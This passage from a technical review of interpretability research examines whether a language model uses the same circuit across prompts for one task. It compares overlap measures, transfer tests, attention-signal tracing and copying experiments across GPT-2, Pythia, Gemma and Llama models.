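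One way to find a circuit for a single prompt is to score the edges on the prompt and on several paraphrases of it, build a circuit from each set of scores, and keep the circuit that best reproduces the model's output on the original prompt. With nine paraphrases, circuits with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached an average NDF of about 0.6 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Without paraphrases, reaching that score took about 200,000 edges. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases didn't help, perhaps because it gives less weight to edges that matter only on the original prompt.

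This procedure makes the circuits more faithful but harder to compare. The best circuit for a prompt may come from the scores of a paraphrase, and a different set of paraphrases may produce a different best circuit. Two prompts could then appear to have different circuits only because of the choice of paraphrases.

The corrupt prompt also affects what a circuit contains. Wu and Barez replace the whole question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leave the options unchanged, so their circuits capture how the model relates the question to the options. An earlier benchmark changed the option labels from letters to numbers, and Wu and Barez note that its circuits consist mainly of edges for matching labels. Differences between these two kinds of circuit would reflect the choice of corruption more than the prompts.

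### What to compare an overlap score with

Wu and Barez report an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.3 between indirect object circuits found on different prompts. Two circuits of 500 edges with this similarity share about 231 edges, or 46% of each circuit, so the overlap is larger than 0.3 may sound.

Random circuits of the same size show how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets of $m$ and $n$ elements out of a total of $N$ share $mn/N$ elements on average. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this setup, so two random circuits of 500 edges would share about 8, for a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.008. The observed overlap is almost 40 times that. For one prompt, Wu and Barez also compared seven circuits of 500 edges: the task-level circuit, the prompt's own circuit and five from other prompts. All seven had 66 edges in common, while random circuits would have practically none.

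Random circuits are an easy baseline to beat, however, because some elements are important on almost any input. Suppose every attribution graph has 50 features, including the same 10 that are active on nearly all text, like the supposed climate change feature that Ronge and colleagues found. Graphs from two unrelated prompts that share only those 10 would have a Jaccard similarity of 10/90 = 0.11, whereas random draws from a dictionary of millions would give almost 0. A stricter baseline is the overlap between circuits from unrelated prompts, pruned and matched in the same way.

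Friedman and Song's data show how much this kind of control can matter. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graphs counted as newly active, and 27.2% of those in the original graphs counted as no longer active. Friedman and Song then measured how much activations changed on prompts about facts they hadn't edited. When they ignored any change smaller than the 99th percentile of those changes, the shares fell to 14.0% and 3.2%. One feature with no interpretable pattern was among the most changed in 12 of 25 mostly unrelated edits, so it probably reflects the editing technique rather than any particular fact.

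These baselines show whether an overlap is higher than expected from unrelated circuits. To judge whether it is low, a researcher needs to repeat the extraction on other prompts of the same kind and compare their overlaps. Suppose circuits from pairs of prompts with common words have an average overlap of 0.3, and a circuit from a common-word prompt has an overlap of 0.28 with one from a rare-word prompt. The 0.28 would be weak evidence of a separate mechanism, because the overlap is almost as low when both prompts use common words. An overlap of 0.05 between the two kinds would need an explanation.

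For indirect object identification, the prompts that Wu and Barez call paraphrases serve this purpose because they are other prompts from the same dataset. When they compared seven circuits, 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one found on the original prompt. The model may not use those edges on that prompt, or the scoring method may have missed them. The edge lists can't show which, so one has to run the circuit with and without the edges, or do a transfer test, which checks whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt still works on another.

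## Whether prompts for one task share a circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by averaging over many sentences, and most later studies of other tasks also averaged over prompts. Averaging produces one circuit even if the model handles the prompts differently, so researchers who use it are assuming that each task has one mechanism.

The usual check on a finished circuit doesn't test this assumption either. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with prompts for entity binding, in which the model reads what each of several boxes contains and then names the contents of one. They looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges, and measured its faithfulness on each task. A score of 1 means the circuit favours the right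 answer over a wrong one as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits fail on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both sets. About 15% of its edges occur only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 28% in both, so it is mostly two different circuits combined. A faithful circuit for IOI could also be a combination of different circuits. Checking this requires finding a separate circuit for each prompt, or at least for each type of prompt.

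### Tracing why a head attends

Franco and colleagues use ACC++ (for "attention-causal communication") to trace why each head attended where it did on a single prompt. The method needs neither a corrupted prompt nor a dictionary.

The method starts from the score a head computes for attending from one token to another. Leaving aside constant offsets and the treatment of word order, singular value decomposition splits this score into separate channels:

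$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{r}\sigma_r\,(x_q\cdot u_r)\,(v_r\cdot x_k)$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the stream vectors at the token the head attends from and the token it attends to. Channel $r$ pairs a direction $u_r$ for $x_q$ with a direction $v_r$ for $x_k$, and $\sigma_r$ is the channel's strength. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels. They come from the head's weights, so channel 7 of a given head is the same on every prompt.

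The stream vector is the sum of everything written to it, so each channel's contribution can be split among the heads, MLPs and token codes that wrote it. A candidate signal is what one component writes into one channel. If $\sigma_r$ is 2, an MLP writes 0.5 along $u_r$, and $x_k$ extends 3 along $v_r$, the MLP's signal adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the score.

The attention weight on a token also depends on the scores of other tokens, so the method uses gradients to estimate how much each signal affects the weight, not just the score. It then removes signals, starting with the most influential, until the weight drops below 2.5 times what an even spread of attention would give. At the twentieth token, an even spread is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.125. Suppose the head puts a weight of 0.6 on a name, removing one signal lowers this to 0.3, and removing a second lowers it to 0.1. Those two signals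 become edges of the circuit. The researchers start with the components that act directly on the answer's logit and work backwards through the model, repeating the search for every attention head they reach.

In a separate test on IOI, removing or strengthening the signals found this way changed the models' performance much more than doing the same to random signals. This is evidence that the edges matter, though it doesn't show that each prompt's list of edges is complete.

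### Three models, three groupings

Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in 15 wordings, such as "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". Each wording came in both name orders, ABBA and BABA, with 100 examples of each combination, for a total of 3,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, they traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly. The average circuit had 80 to 94 nodes, depending on the model.

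They then computed the Jaccard distance between each pair of circuits and grouped the circuits by hierarchical clustering. This starts with each circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between them. They did this separately for nodes, edges, and edges labelled with the channel that carries the signal.

The groups were blurred when circuits were compared by their nodes, clearer when compared by their edges, and clearest when compared by their labelled edges. Suppose head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) affects head 9.9 through channel 4 on one prompt and channel 7 on another. The two circuits share both nodes and the edge between them, but their labelled edges differ. GPT-2 small has only 156 possible nodes, compared with 10,296 possible edges and 658,944 possible labelled edges, so two circuits can have mostly the same nodes but pass different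 information between them.

The groupings differed by model. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two blocks, one for each name order. Pythia-160M is about the same size and has a similar architecture, but its circuits grouped by wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma's circuits tended slightly to split by name order, but several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings.

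These blocks are visible on a colour map, but the differences in distance are modest. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for two prompts with the same name order are 2% to 4% closer than the average pair. That comparison understates the effect, because half of all pairs have the same name order and pull the average down. The next table corrects for this with rough calculations from the published averages.

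| Model | How much closer circuits are with the same name order than with different ones | How much closer circuits are with the same wording than with different ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6% | 7% |
| Pythia-160M | 3% | 12% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2% | 3% |

By this measure, wording accounts for about as much of the variation in GPT-2 small as name order does, even though the prompts cluster mainly by name order. In every model, most of the variation is between prompts that have the same name order or wording.

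Circuit size also accounts for some of the distances, at least in Gemma. Gemma's average circuit has about 140 labelled edges for the wording that begins "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]", and about 647 for the one that begins "Friends [B] and [A] found a [OBJECT]". Two circuits of those sizes can't have a Jaccard similarity above 0.22. Franco and colleagues reasonably take the variation in size as a further sign that the circuits differ, but it doesn't show that the model does anything different at the steps both circuits contain.

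### Representative circuits

Franco and colleagues compare families using a representative circuit from each, the member with the lowest average distance to the others. Unlike an average, it is a circuit the method found on one prompt, so it can't combine two mechanisms as the circuit for addition and entity binding did. The more the circuits in a family differ, the less typical its representative is. When they are almost as far apart as circuits in general, the representative is better read as an example than as a description of every prompt in the group.

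For each attention head in a representative, the researchers add up all the incoming signals, separately for the token that the head attends from and the token it attends to. They can then compare heads in two circuits by the cosine similarity of these sums. The comparison covers content as well as identity, and between the ABBA and BABA representatives of GPT-2 small it gives three kinds of result:

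- Head 5.9 receives almost the same signals in both circuits, so it seems to do the same thing regardless of name order.
- Head 3.2 in the BABA circuit receives signals at the attending token that closely match those of head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. Different heads apparently do similar work.
- Head 9.9, which copies the answer to the output in both circuits, receives very different signals, with a negative cosine similarity.

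A list of shared heads would count head 9.9 as a match and miss the pair 3.2 and 4.7.

In Pythia-160M, information can follow much the same route for two prompts even when they belong to different clusters. The wordings "working at the [PLACE]" and "commuting to the [PLACE]" form separate clusters, but when Franco and colleagues compared the signals in the clusters' representatives, most heads matched nearly one to one, with only the words changed. Wordings further apart in the clustering had much weaker matches. In Gemma, even two wordings with overlapping clusters matched only in part. Head 5.0 was almost identical in both, while heads 1.4 and 8.1 were present in both but had nearly unrelated signals.

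### How GPT-2 small finds the name in each order

The BABA representative is the circuit for the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The answer, "Kelly", is the second of the two names. According to the automatic labels, four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that means "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 attends from the final "to" to the repeated "Jack" and writes the same signal at "to". Head 9.9 matches the two signals, attends to "Kelly" and copies it.

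This can't work for the representative ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the answer, "Justin", comes first. Instead, heads in the first two layers mark "Justin" with a more general signal, labelled "structural or sequence-completing token". At the final "to", head 8.6 writes a signal about words that repeat or mirror an earlier element, which directs head 9.9's attention to "Justin".

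The last steps use nearly the same heads in both circuits. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the repeated name, and heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend to the answer. On both prompts, the model therefore still discards the repeated name and outputs the other, as Wang and colleagues described. The circuits differ in how the model marks the other name so that head 9.9 attends to it.

This explanation is tentative for two reasons. First, the two representatives differ in wording as well as name order, so some of the differences between them may not come from name order. Second, the labels are a language model's summaries of the texts on which each signal is strong. The examples behind "second item in a parallel pair" are mostly computer code and formulas, such as "arr1, arr2", so applying that label to names in a sentence is an inference. A direct test of the explanation would be to swap the "second item"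 signal for its ABBA counterpart and check whether head 9.9 then attends to the wrong name.

Many signals have no convincing label. To count those that do, Franco and colleagues ran an automatic procedure on the circuits of 100 prompts. One language model described each signal based on the 40 pairs of tokens in ordinary text on which the signal scored highest. Another model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those pairs and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted significantly more of the top pairs than of the random ones. For instance, if it accepted 12 top pairs and 3 random ones, the probability of such a gap by chance would be about 0.004.

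By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is lenient, because a vague description can meet it. The judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% in the three models, compared with 76% in an earlier study of SAE features. Guessing would give 50%.

### Components recur while neurons and features change

Other evidence seems to favour one circuit per task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and easier and harder sets of science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with about 2 to 4 billion parameters each. A prompt's circuit was the highest-scoring 10% of units, and the task circuit was every unit that appeared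 in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

To measure consistency within a task, they took the share of each prompt's circuit $C_i$ that lies in the task circuit $S$, and averaged it over $n$ prompts:

$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 20 of them are in the task circuit, its share is 83%.

They also ablated the task circuit. Its necessity is the extra accuracy lost compared with ablating an equally large random set of other units, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. Its specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when another of the six tasks' circuits is ablated instead. A gap of zero means that ablating another task's circuit reduces accuracy as much, on average, as ablating the task's own.

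The researchers ran everything twice, scoring units once with EAP-IG and once with RelP. EAP-IG is the version of attribution patching that averages gradients between two prompts. RelP replaces the gradient with one that treats attention patterns and normalisation as constants. The table lists the EAP-IG result before the RelP result.

| Measure | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
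|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Necessity (average) | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (average, percentage points) | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Prompts for the same task share most of their components but hardly any of their neurons. The shared components matter for the task, though this is much less clear when RelP selects them. They also matter about as much for other tasks, so ablating the circuit for science questions would hurt addition roughly as much as ablating the addition circuit. The few neurons that recur across a task's prompts, however, matter mainly for that task.

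Part of the consistency follows from the small number of components available. Gemma-2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and a circuit contains 24. With EAP-IG, nearly all of those 24 are MLP blocks (23.7 on average for addition prompts). Any two selections of 24 from the same 26 blocks share at least 22, whatever the prompts are about. High reuse and low specificity therefore both result from the method selecting almost every MLP block every time.

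This explanation fits the Llama and Qwen models less well, because their circuits include many attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six task circuits. One head attended mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever words were relevant to the task. Heads like the latter two could do something useful and similar in every task, so Li and Subramani raise the possibility that reuse across tasks reflects general-purpose components rather than a failure of the method.

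Components found in only one of two task circuits weren't specific to that task either, except for addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed, on average, 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The researchers repeated the analysis on Gemma-2 2B with SAE features. Feature reuse averaged 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, while component reuse was over 90% on every task. Much of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where feature reuse was 41%. Features were about as specific as neurons. A dictionary four times as large, tested on three tasks, gave about the same reuse on two of them and slightly less on addition, so feature splitting doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low figures.

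In IOI, 256 features occurred in at least half of the prompts' circuits, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, so the model would almost never produce it. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt.

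The comparison is slightly uneven, because a prompt's own circuit contained between about 1,100 and 3,100 features, far more than 256. Still, the conclusion is plausible, and it doesn't imply a new mechanism for every prompt. We would expect prompts about Kelly and Justin to activate different name features even if the model handled both in the same way. Researchers would have to group those features by role before they could call the circuits different.

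### Testing whether a circuit carries over

Transfer tests check more directly than overlap whether prompts share a circuit. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the prompt's complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, one IOI variant had three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on other variants of the same task, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise would explain.

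| Task | Both directions work | Only one works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Transfer also varied greatly by task. Every circuit for sequence completion, a version of the copying task, worked on the other variants, but only 3 of 21 IOI pairs transferred both ways. The IOI result, obtained with different prompts and a different method, supports Franco and colleagues' claim that there is no single IOI circuit.

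A transfer counts as failed here if faithfulness drops detectably, even by a small amount. Some drops were large. In Qwen, the circuit for naming the contents of the first box in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that box and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The drop grew with the distance between positions.

Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous. The circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs plus an extra step, or the two circuits may share some parts and differ in others. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. Edge overlap predicted the outcome poorly. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that failed both ways, so overlap alone couldn't distinguish the first two groups.

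Rai and colleagues suggest clustering prompts by their edge scores, without using task or variant labels, and then finding one circuit per cluster. The resulting circuits were faithful to different subsets of the prompts. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is sensible because prompts could also cluster by length or vocabulary.

### Features that recur for one concept

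Attribution graphs offer another way to look for a common core. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built graphs that end in the score of a linear probe instead of an output logit. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in the stream vector, here toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness or the need for multi-step reasoning. Each prompt's graph shows which cross-layer transcoder features raised or lowered the probe's score.

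One prompt can have different circuits for different targets, the outputs that the graphs trace. On the same prompts in Gemma-2 2B, removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the next token in 92% to 100% of cases and barely affected the toxicity probe's score. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered its score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. A comparison between prompts therefore makes sense only if both graphs have the same kind of target.

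For each concept, Palit and colleagues took the features that best predicted the probe's score and counted how often they appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts. These features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers conclude that the graphs have a stable core but differ at the periphery.

The figure is weaker evidence of a shared circuit than it looks. A feature that appears on one prompt in a hundred can't help much in predicting scores across all the prompts, so choosing features for their predictive value already favours those that recur. Random features are also an easy baseline to beat, as random circuits are. All graphs for a concept end in the same probe direction, so features that write along it have an advantage on every prompt.

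A feature that recurs across prompts may not represent the concept being studied. The most informative sentiment feature was present in 87 of 100 cases, but it was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably marks the text as a review. A reasoning feature appeared on 71 reasoning prompts and on none of the prompts that only required recalling a fact, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which may be common in that dataset rather than essential to reasoning. Like the shared IOI features that encode the template, these features recur because the prompts resemble one another, and recurrence alone doesn't show that they carry out the task.

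### How far unit, method and task explain the differences

Two of the studies appear to conflict most sharply on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues find no consistent circuit, even among prompts with the same wording, while Li and Subramani find that more than 90% of each prompt's components recur. Most of this conflict disappears when the results are compared at a similar level of detail. Li and Subramani count whole MLP blocks and heads, whereas Franco and colleagues count signals in single channels. When Li and Subramani count SAE features instead, reuse for IOI in Gemma drops to 22%. Franco and colleagues likewise find more similarity between wordings when they count nodes. In both studies, coarse units recur across prompts, but what passes through them varies.

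Changing the scoring method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. For the same model, task and type of component, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, had a similarity of 0.56. ACC++ also differs in that it traces the causes of attention but not what an MLP reads, so it suits a task that depends mainly on where heads attend, such as IOI, better than one that depends on stored facts.

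Whether prompts share a circuit also depends on the task. Copying circuits transferred between all the variants Rai and colleagues tried, and features recurred far more in addition than in the science questions. Results for IOI, the standard example since 2022, may therefore not generalize well to other tasks. IOI also requires the model to distinguish two name orders, which a simpler copying task doesn't contain.

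Unit, method and task don't explain why the prompts grouped differently in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, since Franco and colleagues used the same ones for both models. The models may have learned different ways to do IOI, though some of the variation between prompts could be noise in the extraction. The clustering and the signals alone don't show whether the ABBA circuit would fail on BABA prompts. In GPT-2 small, running each family's representative on prompts with the other name order, with the wording held fixed, would show whether the two families are different mechanisms or two descriptions of the same one.

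## When different-looking circuits compute the same thing

Two circuits with different edges may be two mechanisms, or they may be two of the many circuits the search method could have found for the same mechanism. Transfer tests help distinguish these cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran them on literal sequence copying, where the words can change while the required computation stays the same.

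### Copying common and rare words

Each prompt consists of five words, a target word to be copied, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, for a total of 21 positions. Four conditions each use words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words occur in the training text of the Pythia models. A fifth condition, the control, draws on all four bands and favours common words, as ordinary text does. Because rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, the researchers used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of lengths.

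The study covered five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, the researchers generated three independent datasets, called draws, and found one circuit per draw, for a total of 75 circuits. The four larger models copy correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest model copies correctly only 30% of the time on the rarest words and 67% on the most common, so its results are harder to interpret.

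The search method, ACDC, starts with every connection between attention heads and MLP blocks and tests the edges one at a time. It replaces what an edge carries with the value from a corrupt prompt that lacks the repetition. If $C$ is the set of edges still in the circuit, ACDC removes edge $e$ when

$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{C\setminus e}\big)-\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{C}\big)<\tau$$

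Here $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_C$ are the next-token probabilities of the full model and the circuit. The KL divergence measures how much they differ, and is 0 when they are identical. The paper omits the second term from the rule, but the finished circuits diverge from the full model by more than 100 times $\tau$, so the rule must apply to the increase at each step. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.001 and the divergence so far is 0.2. ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.2006, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.203. Removed edges stay out while ACDC tests the rest, so each decision depends on earlier ones.

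The resulting circuits contain about 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 3% in the largest. In the four larger models, each circuit keeps at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model intact nearly always destroys the model's ability to copy, leaving at most one right answer in 225.

### Different edges, similar performance

The next table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the edges in two circuits. The universal core consists of the edges that occur in the circuits for all five conditions.

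| Model | Similarity, same band | Similarity, different bands | Universal core's accuracy, as a share of the full circuit's | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same word-frequency band have an average similarity of only 0.385. A circuit for common words and one for rare words would probably have a similarity of around 0.37, and someone who saw only that pair might conclude that the model uses two mechanisms. The difference between same-band and cross-band similarity is statistically significant in every model, so the band does affect which edges ACDC selects, but the difference is only 0.013 to 0.032.

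Transfer efficiency measures whether the parts of a circuit outside the universal core help its own band more than other bands. The researchers start with the core, add a circuit's band-specific edges, and record how much accuracy rises on each condition:

$$\text{TE}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other four conditions}}{\text{gain on the circuit's own condition}}$$

A value of 1 means the added edges help all conditions equally, and a value near 0 means they help only their own condition. In Pythia-1.4B the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, which gives a value of 0.97. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Without the core, the band-specific edges scored 0%.

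It is unclear which edges this test added. The paper defines band-specific edges as those selected in only one condition, and another of its analyses finds that such edges add almost nothing. Yet in every model, the gains on a circuit's own condition match the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. These results seem compatible only if the test added all of the circuit's edges outside the core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. In that case, transfer efficiency still shows that whole circuits carry over between bands, which is the main point, but it doesn't isolate the effect of edges found in a single band.

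Leaving those edges out gives better evidence about them. When the researchers kept only edges selected in at least three of the five conditions, they closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuits in models above 70 million parameters. The edges that differ most between bands are therefore almost entirely dispensable. They are also unstable, since 87% to 93% of the edges found in only one condition appeared in just one of the three draws, while 57% to 82% of the universal edges appeared in all three.

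The universal core also contains the heads expected to do the copying. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer, as induction heads do. Many of the band-specific edges involve heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

### Small differences that remain

Circuits still did slightly better on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to using corrupt prompts for ablation, because the advantage disappeared when they set the ablated values to zero instead. That test is informative in Pythia-160M, where the added edges still raised accuracy by about 13 points on their own band and on the others. But in models with 410 million parameters or more, setting the values to zero left the circuits barely working, so there was hardly any advantage to detect.

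Replacing the ablated values with averages kept the circuits working better. The advantage was no longer statistically significant, but it grew to 5 to 7 points in the three largest models. A weak preference for a circuit's own band therefore remains possible. The main test could also miss small effects, because the smallest advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

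Transfer also depended on direction, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers' explanation is that the rare-word circuits are larger and tend to contain the edges of the common-word circuits. Rare words might also need an extra step, as in the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found between easier and harder variants of a task.

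One sign that the model does treat rare words differently is that its predictions settle later for them. The researchers converted the stream vector at each layer into a prediction, as if the model ended there. The prediction settled 61% to 72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78% to 90% of the way through for rare words. The researchers found no explanation for the delay, which also occurs in the full models.

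### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

All these accuracies come from edge-level evaluation, in which only the selected edges carry their normal values. Many studies instead use source-level evaluation, which leaves all of a component's outgoing edges intact if the circuit contains any of them. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head 2.1 to head 5.3, and head 2.1 also writes to 40 other components. In an edge-level test, only head 5.3 receives head 2.1's normal output, while the other 40 receive its output on the corrupt prompt. In a source-level test, all 41 receive the normal output.

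The universal core's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether it is tested at edge level or source level. In Pythia-1.4B, it copies correctly 12% of the time at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap is 22 points even in the smallest model. A source-level test would make the core look like a nearly complete circuit, even though most of its performance depends on connections that ACDC didn't select.

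Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. If one circuit contains an edge from head 2.1 to head 5.3 and another contains an edge from head 2.1 to head 6.0, both tests restore every edge leaving head 2.1. This is acceptable for testing a claim about which components matter, but testing a claim about which edges matter requires restoring only the edges in the circuit.

### Swapping internal states between bands

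Bayat Makou and colleagues used interchange interventions to test the models without relying on the circuits. They took the stream vector at the final position of a prompt in one band, inserted it into a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model output the first prompt's target word. Models above 70 million parameters output that word at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

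This is good evidence that common and rare words end up in the same format. It is weaker evidence of how the model arrives at that format, because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the model may already have copied the answer to the final position. Two different mechanisms could pass the test if both write the answer in the same way.

### A second task, and a task with two real mechanisms

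The researchers repeated the main transfer tests on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. They compared three frequency bands matched for word length and used a fourth band and a control condition as secondary checks. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

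Only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage, 1.9 percentage points, on a circuit's own band. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and in four of the five models, circuits now transferred better from common words to rare ones. This supports the view that circuit size caused the one-sided transfer in copying. The researchers didn't repeat the interchange interventions on this task.

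High transfer would mean little if these tests always found it, so the researchers also trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and output the token that followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the given token in a fixed table that it memorised in training.

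Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, while ablating MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the usual search on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard similarity of 0.789 and worked on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.211 and a transfer efficiency of −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

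This positive control shows that the tests can detect two mechanisms, but those mechanisms were easy to separate because they relied on different types of component. Two mechanisms that use the same heads to carry different information would be much harder to detect, and the main experiment didn't examine features inside components or search for a separate circuit at each token position.

### Why one model can have many circuits

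Circuits that look different can compute the same thing partly because models contain redundant parts. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over when researchers ablate the heads that usually copy the answer in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. McGrath and colleagues call this kind of compensation the Hydra effect.

Redundant parts can also work in parallel. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research on step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B that found several routes writing the answer to the residual stream at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text.

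When either of two routes is enough, ACDC keeps the one it tests second. Suppose a model can carry a word through head P or head Q. If ACDC tests P first, it removes P, because this changes little while Q still works. It then keeps Q, because removing Q as well would break the task. If ACDC tests Q first, it keeps P instead. The two circuits differ at this step, although the model and the prompts are the same.

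This can happen even when the order of testing stays the same. If two edges have nearly equal effects, a slightly different set of prompts can push one of them below the threshold. The researchers checked this by ranking edges with a separate importance score. Edges selected in only one condition typically ranked at or beyond the cutoff for a circuit of that size, while universal edges ranked well inside it.

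The evidence supports noisy selection and several workable circuits, but it doesn't show that the model has several independent copying mechanisms. Removing any one circuit nearly always destroys copying, so the edges outside it don't form a complete backup. The circuits more likely share a common core and differ outside it.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers can test every possible circuit in a very small network, but large models have far too many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

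They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as a series of logic gates. On average, a circuit had about 536 valid descriptions, for a total of 45,543. A circuit can have more than one because someone has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if activations above 0.3 count as 1, and "A and B" if the cutoff is 0.7 instead.

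The researchers also tried starting from an algorithm. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose states matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, checking that a swap in the network had the same effect as the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Even with only two algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. An explanation can therefore pass an interchange test without being the only one that does.

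As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

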